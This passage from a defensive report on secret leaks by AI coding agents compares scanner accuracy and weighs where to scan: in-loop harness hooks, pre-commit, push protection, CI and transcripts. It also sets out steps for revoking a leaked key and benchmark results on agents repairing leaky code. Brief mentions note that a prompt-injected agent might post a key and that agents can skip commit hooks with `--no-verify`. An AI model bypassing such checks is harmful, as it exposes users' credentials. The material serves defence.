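Mishra's own scanner had a different fault. It missed every key for the email service SendGrid that ended in a hyphen, or one in 64 of those keys if the last character is random. The scanners' test suites didn't catch these faults because they always put the key in the same position, usually inside quotation marks.

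### Measured accuracy

Precision is the share of a scanner's alerts that are real secrets, and recall is the share of real secrets that the scanner reports. Rahman, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *IssueGuard*, measured both on text from GitHub issues. They compared two standard scanners with CodeBERT, a small language model they trained to judge each suspicious string from the text around it.

In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) tested models on SecretBench, a widely used collection of hardcoded secrets. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) covers 194 credentials in live web applications.

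| Material | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub issues | TruffleHog 3.0 | 55% | 94% |
| | Gitleaks 8.18 | 49% | 90% |
| | CodeBERT | 92% | 93% |
| 178 popular repositories | CodeBERT | 51% | 87% |
| SecretBench, with duplicates | GraphCodeBERT | 97% | 98% |
| | Random forest | 96% | 86% |
| SecretBench, unique samples only | GraphCodeBERT | 91% | 92% |
| | Random forest | 85% | 56% |
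| Live web applications | TruffleHog | not compared here | 37% |
| | SecretSifter | not compared here | 78% |

Scanner results depend as much on the test material as on the choice of tool. TruffleHog found 94% of the secrets in issues but only 37% of those in live web applications, where it was still the best of the scanners that read only static files. SecretSifter, which also considers how an application runs, is the researchers' own tool.

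Some of these figures overstate how well the detectors work. Rahman and colleagues used 761 patterns to collect their test strings, so a secret that matched none of the patterns doesn't count as a miss. In SecretBench, 69% of the samples are exact duplicates, so the same sample can appear in both the training and test data. Recall fell when Soltaniani and Ghafari tested only on unique samples.

Mishra compared scanners on ten types of key and found no statistically significant difference in recall. TruffleHog did poorly when each file held a single key, partly because it reports an AWS access key only when the matching secret is nearby, but it found 83% of the keys in a realistic settings file. In 292,527 lines of real code, TruffleHog raised 0.23 alerts per 1,000 lines, Gitleaks 0.21 and Mishra's scanner 0.03. But most of the TruffleHog and Gitleaks alerts came from Mishra's own project,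 which contains imitation keys that Mishra's scanner skips.

A team can compare scanners by planting dummy keys for the services it uses in the places where its agents write, then counting how many each scanner finds. The team learns more from this test than from the evidence above, which does not identify a best scanner.

### From accuracy to false alarms

Precision also depends on how rare secrets are in the material. Suppose that 15 of 1,000 commits contain a secret, and that a scanner has 90% recall and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean commits. These rates are illustrative:

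```
15 × 90%  = 13.5 true alerts, 1.5 secrets missed
985 × 1%  = 9.9 false alerts
precision = 13.5 / 23.4 = 58%
```

If only 3 commits in 1,000 contained a secret, the same scanner's precision would fall to 21%. The rarity of secrets may also explain why CodeBERT's precision fell so far on the 178 repositories while its recall fell only a little.

Precision measured on a balanced sample needs to be recalculated for the share of secrets among the strings a scanner checks in use. *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a score of 98.5% for a fine-tuned Llama model, on a measure that combines precision and recall. Half of the 3,000 test strings were secrets. If the model's precision and recall on that test were both 98.5%, half of its alerts would be false in a setting where only 1.5% of strings were secrets.

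Vendors' claims can be ambiguous too. Sonar advertises a false-positive rate below 5%. If this means that 5% of clean commits trigger an alert, the example above would produce 49 false alerts. If it means that 5% of alerts are false, there would be about one.

A scanner that blocks commands needs to raise fewer false alarms than one that only sends reports to a reviewer. According to GitGuardian (2026), developers who are stopped a few times a day over keys that no longer work turn the scanner off. Since 20 November 2026, its command-line tool, ggshield, has ignored keys that the service has confirmed are invalid.

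### Leaks that never reach the repository

If the agent in the payment example had fixed the test without copying the key into it, the key would still have reached the model provider and the transcript. Git would have no record of it, so no scan of the repository could find it. The same is true of a key that an agent sends in a call to an outside tool. Sonar says that the key may also be in the logs of a gateway between the company and the provider, and that a team can't search the provider's logs for it.

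Catching such a leak requires a scan inside the agent's loop. GitGuardian's *Prevent leaks with AI Hooks* describes one that uses the harness's hooks at three points: when the user submits a prompt, before a tool runs and after it has run. The command `cat .env` contains no secret, so a check of the command's text alone would let it through. The scan of the output would find the key, but by then the command has run, and the harness determines what the scanner can do:

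| Harness | Secret in a tool's output |
|---|---|
| Codex, Mistral Vibe | The scanner withholds it from the model |
| Claude Code | The scanner withholds output from shell commands and file reads, but only notifies the user about other tools |
| Cursor, VS Code, Copilot CLI | The scanner only notifies the user, and the model receives the secret |
| Junie CLI | No scan of output |

Even when the scanner withholds the output, Codex and Mistral Vibe keep the original in their session files on the laptop. These hooks also fail open, so if the scanner can't log in to GitGuardian, the agent continues unscanned with only a warning. `ggshield machine doctor` checks for this.

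GitGuardian's hooks send the text to its servers for scanning, so users have to trust another company with their secrets. Sonar says its equivalent scans files on the developer's machine in about a tenth of a second each. Sonar's tool covers prompts, file reads or both, depending on the agent.

### Where to scan

Each later scan can prevent less:

| Scan | What it can still prevent | What is too late |
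|---|---|---|
| Before text enters the context | The model provider receiving the secret | Any effect of a command that has already run |
| Before a commit | The secret entering the project's history | Copies in the context and transcript |
| Push protection | The secret reaching the code host | Copies in the local history |
| CI | A merge or release | Copying by anyone who could read the uploaded branch |
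| Package or website build | Publication | Any earlier exposure in the repository |
| Transcripts and logs | Further spread, and theft from old files | Reading by the provider or anyone with access to the log |

When a scan before a commit finds a secret, removing it only requires editing a file. Git can run the scanner automatically through a hook, but anyone, including an agent, can skip that hook with `git commit --no-verify`. GitHub also lets an agent request a scan through its MCP server, in repositories that pay for Secret Protection. The agent runs this scan in response to a prompt or instruction (GitHub, 2026), so it can't replace an automatic check.

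Push protection doesn't depend on the developer's machine. It blocks uploads from the command line and the website and, according to GitHub's *What is push protection?*, also covers requests through the MCP server on public repositories. This MCP coverage could stop a prompt-injected agent from posting a recognised key in a public comment, but not from sending the key to another website.

GitHub's push protection blocks only supported types of secret, and some of those are off by default. In April 2026, GitHub added nine types to the default list, including keys for Cloudflare and PostHog (*Secret scanning pattern updates and product improvements*, 2026). Users can bypass a block. GitHub also doesn't block a secret that already has an alert in the same repository. If the check takes too long, GitHub lets the upload through and scans it afterwards.

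Blocking a push leaves the key in the local commit. The developer has to amend or rebuild that commit, which is easy while nobody else has a copy.

By the time a CI scan runs on a public repository, someone may already have stolen any secret it finds. GitGuardian points out that anyone can monitor GitHub's public feed for new secrets, so it advises owners to treat a leaked secret as permanently compromised. In a private repository, a CI scan can still keep the secret out of a release.

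The build needs its own scan because it can add secrets that the source code doesn't contain, as with the physician's Gemini key. Container images have the same problem. In 2025, GitGuardian searched container registries that companies had accidentally left open to the internet and found secrets in 18% of the images it scanned, about 23,000 in all. 15% of the secrets still worked.

These commands run Gitleaks at three of the stages, and `--redact` keeps it from printing the secrets again:

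```
gitleaks git --pre-commit --staged --redact    # before a commit
gitleaks dir dist/ --redact                    # a finished build
gitleaks dir ~/.claude/projects --redact       # transcripts
```

The last scan should also cover tickets and chat. Among GitGuardian's business customers, 28% of incidents in 2025 occurred entirely outside code, in tools such as Slack and Jira, and only 4% involved both code and those tools. People often miss these leaks when checking by eye. Rahman and colleagues asked 50 people to look for secrets while submitting issue reports, and 66% submitted at least one secret when they worked without a detection tool.

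### Old keys that still work

Finding a leaked secret achieves little if nobody revokes it. Of the secrets that GitGuardian confirmed as valid in 2022, nearly 70% still worked in January 2025 and over 64% still worked in January 2026. Fewer than one in ten of those still working in January 2025 stopped working over the next year, so owners who don't revoke a secret early may never revoke it.

Sonar cites a much more encouraging figure from Verizon, a median of 94 days to deal with a secret leaked in a public repository. This can't describe the same set of secrets as the finding that most still work after three years, since that would put the median above three years. Verizon's figure may cover only secrets that someone eventually fixed.

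Testing whether a secret still works helps a team decide which alerts to handle first, but it doesn't justify ignoring secrets that the test can't confirm as valid. In GitGuardian's data on its business customers, a team that handled only confirmed valid secrets would miss 46% of the critical ones. The scanner had no way to test 1.3 million secrets, of which it rated 17,000 as critical and another 80,000 as high risk.

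The 46% figure depends on GitGuardian's own risk score, and the company sells a product that ranks secrets by that score, but the underlying problem is real. A scanner's results should distinguish keys that the service rejected from keys that nobody could test, and someone should assess the untested keys by what they would give access to. Working keys also vary in risk, and GitGuardian rates about 10% of valid secrets as low-impact, such as keys for test systems.

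### What to do after a leak

Suppose that the shop finds its payment key in a public commit. It should respond in this order:

1. Revoke the key at the payment company. This makes every copy useless at once, including copies the shop will never find.
2. Replace it. The new key should have only the permissions the shop needs, and should go somewhere the agent can't read. Programs that loaded the old key, including any open agent session, need a restart.
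3. Check the payment company's logs for use by anyone else. The search should start from the first moment of exposure, not from the day of the discovery. Refunds, unfamiliar addresses and newly created keys are all warning signs. HashiCorp's *Remediate leaked secrets* warns that an intruder may have set up another way in, which would survive the replacement of the key.
4. Find other copies. They show how the key spread, which programs still depend on it and whether other secrets leaked with it.
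5. Clean the history.

By the fourth step the key no longer works, so searching for its exact text is safe even if the command ends up in a log:

```
grep -rlF 'pay_live_EXAMPLE_4821' ~/shop ~/.claude ~/.codex
```

Revoking first can take the shop's payments offline until the new key is in place, so another guide from GitGuardian advises teams to find out what a secret unlocks, check the logs and work out what will break before they replace it. That is sensible when the secret has reached only a few trusted people or the model provider. But when a powerful key is public, a thief can use it while the team investigates, and an outage usually does less harm. If the service allows two active keys, the shop can mostly avoid this trade-off by creating the new key, switching to it and revoking the old one within minutes.

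Deleting the commit, which many people instinctively do first, leaves other people's copies and forks untouched, as with the committed settings files. The Turing Way's *What do you do if you inadvertently expose sensitive data on GitHub?* quotes GitHub's warning that a removed commit may also remain in cached pages and pull requests. Taking the whole repository offline has the same weakness. GitGuardian found that some credentials from the open container registries still worked after their owners closed public access.

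Cleaning the history is also slow, because it changes the identifiers of later commits and everyone with a copy has to update it. Cleaning too early can erase the record of when the key appeared and who could read it, which the shop needs for the third step. Once the key no longer works, cleaning mainly keeps future scans from reporting it again.

The order is different for information that nobody can revoke, such as the customer billing records in the screenshots described earlier. The only remedy is to remove every reachable copy, which should happen as soon as someone has saved a private record of what was exposed and for how long.

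A key that reached only the model provider is less urgent to replace. GitGuardian still advises replacing it, which takes little work for a test key. GitGuardian doesn't consider a copy in a local session file reason enough to replace a key, though the developer may want to delete the file.

### Repairing the code that leaked

Revoking a leaked key doesn't stop a program from leaking its replacement. If the program writes its key to a log, someone has to fix the program, and many teams would give that job to an agent.

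*SIExBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents fix defects that expose sensitive information. It uses 161 real defects, 70 of which exposed credentials, from 64 popular Python and Java projects. Each agent received the issue report and the faulty code but had no internet access. A repair counted only if the sensitive information no longer appeared and everything that had worked before still worked.

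The best of 18 combinations (six repair systems, each with three models) fixed 39.1% of the defects, while 40.4% were not fixed by any combination. In 62.1% of the failures, the agent produced a working patch that still left the information exposed. Most of these patches changed relevant code but missed part of the leak. Some masked a password in one field but not in a nested one, and others removed a value from one output but left it in another.

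Leaks into log files were among the easier defects, with an average success rate of 43.2%. Defects caused by a missing permission check averaged 22.7%, probably because the agent had to work out who should be allowed to read what.

The three models were inexpensive or openly available. Four newer small models, each run in the same simple harness, fixed 36.0% to 40.4%. Zhang and colleagues didn't test the strongest models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, which may well do better.

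A passing test suite is weak evidence that such a repair worked. On average, the patches passed all the tests of existing behaviour in 65.0% of attempts but passed the exposure tests in only 36.0%. A developer can add a test that uses a dummy key, causes an error and looks for the key in both the log and the error message:

```
def test_key_stays_private(caplog):
    caplog.set_level("DEBUG")
    with pytest.raises(PaymentError) as error:
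        charge(card="declined", api_key="pay_live_DUMMY_0000")
    assert "DUMMY_0000" not in caplog.text + str(error.value)
```

The test should fail before the fix and pass after it. If it passes on the faulty code, it isn't checking the output that exposed the key.
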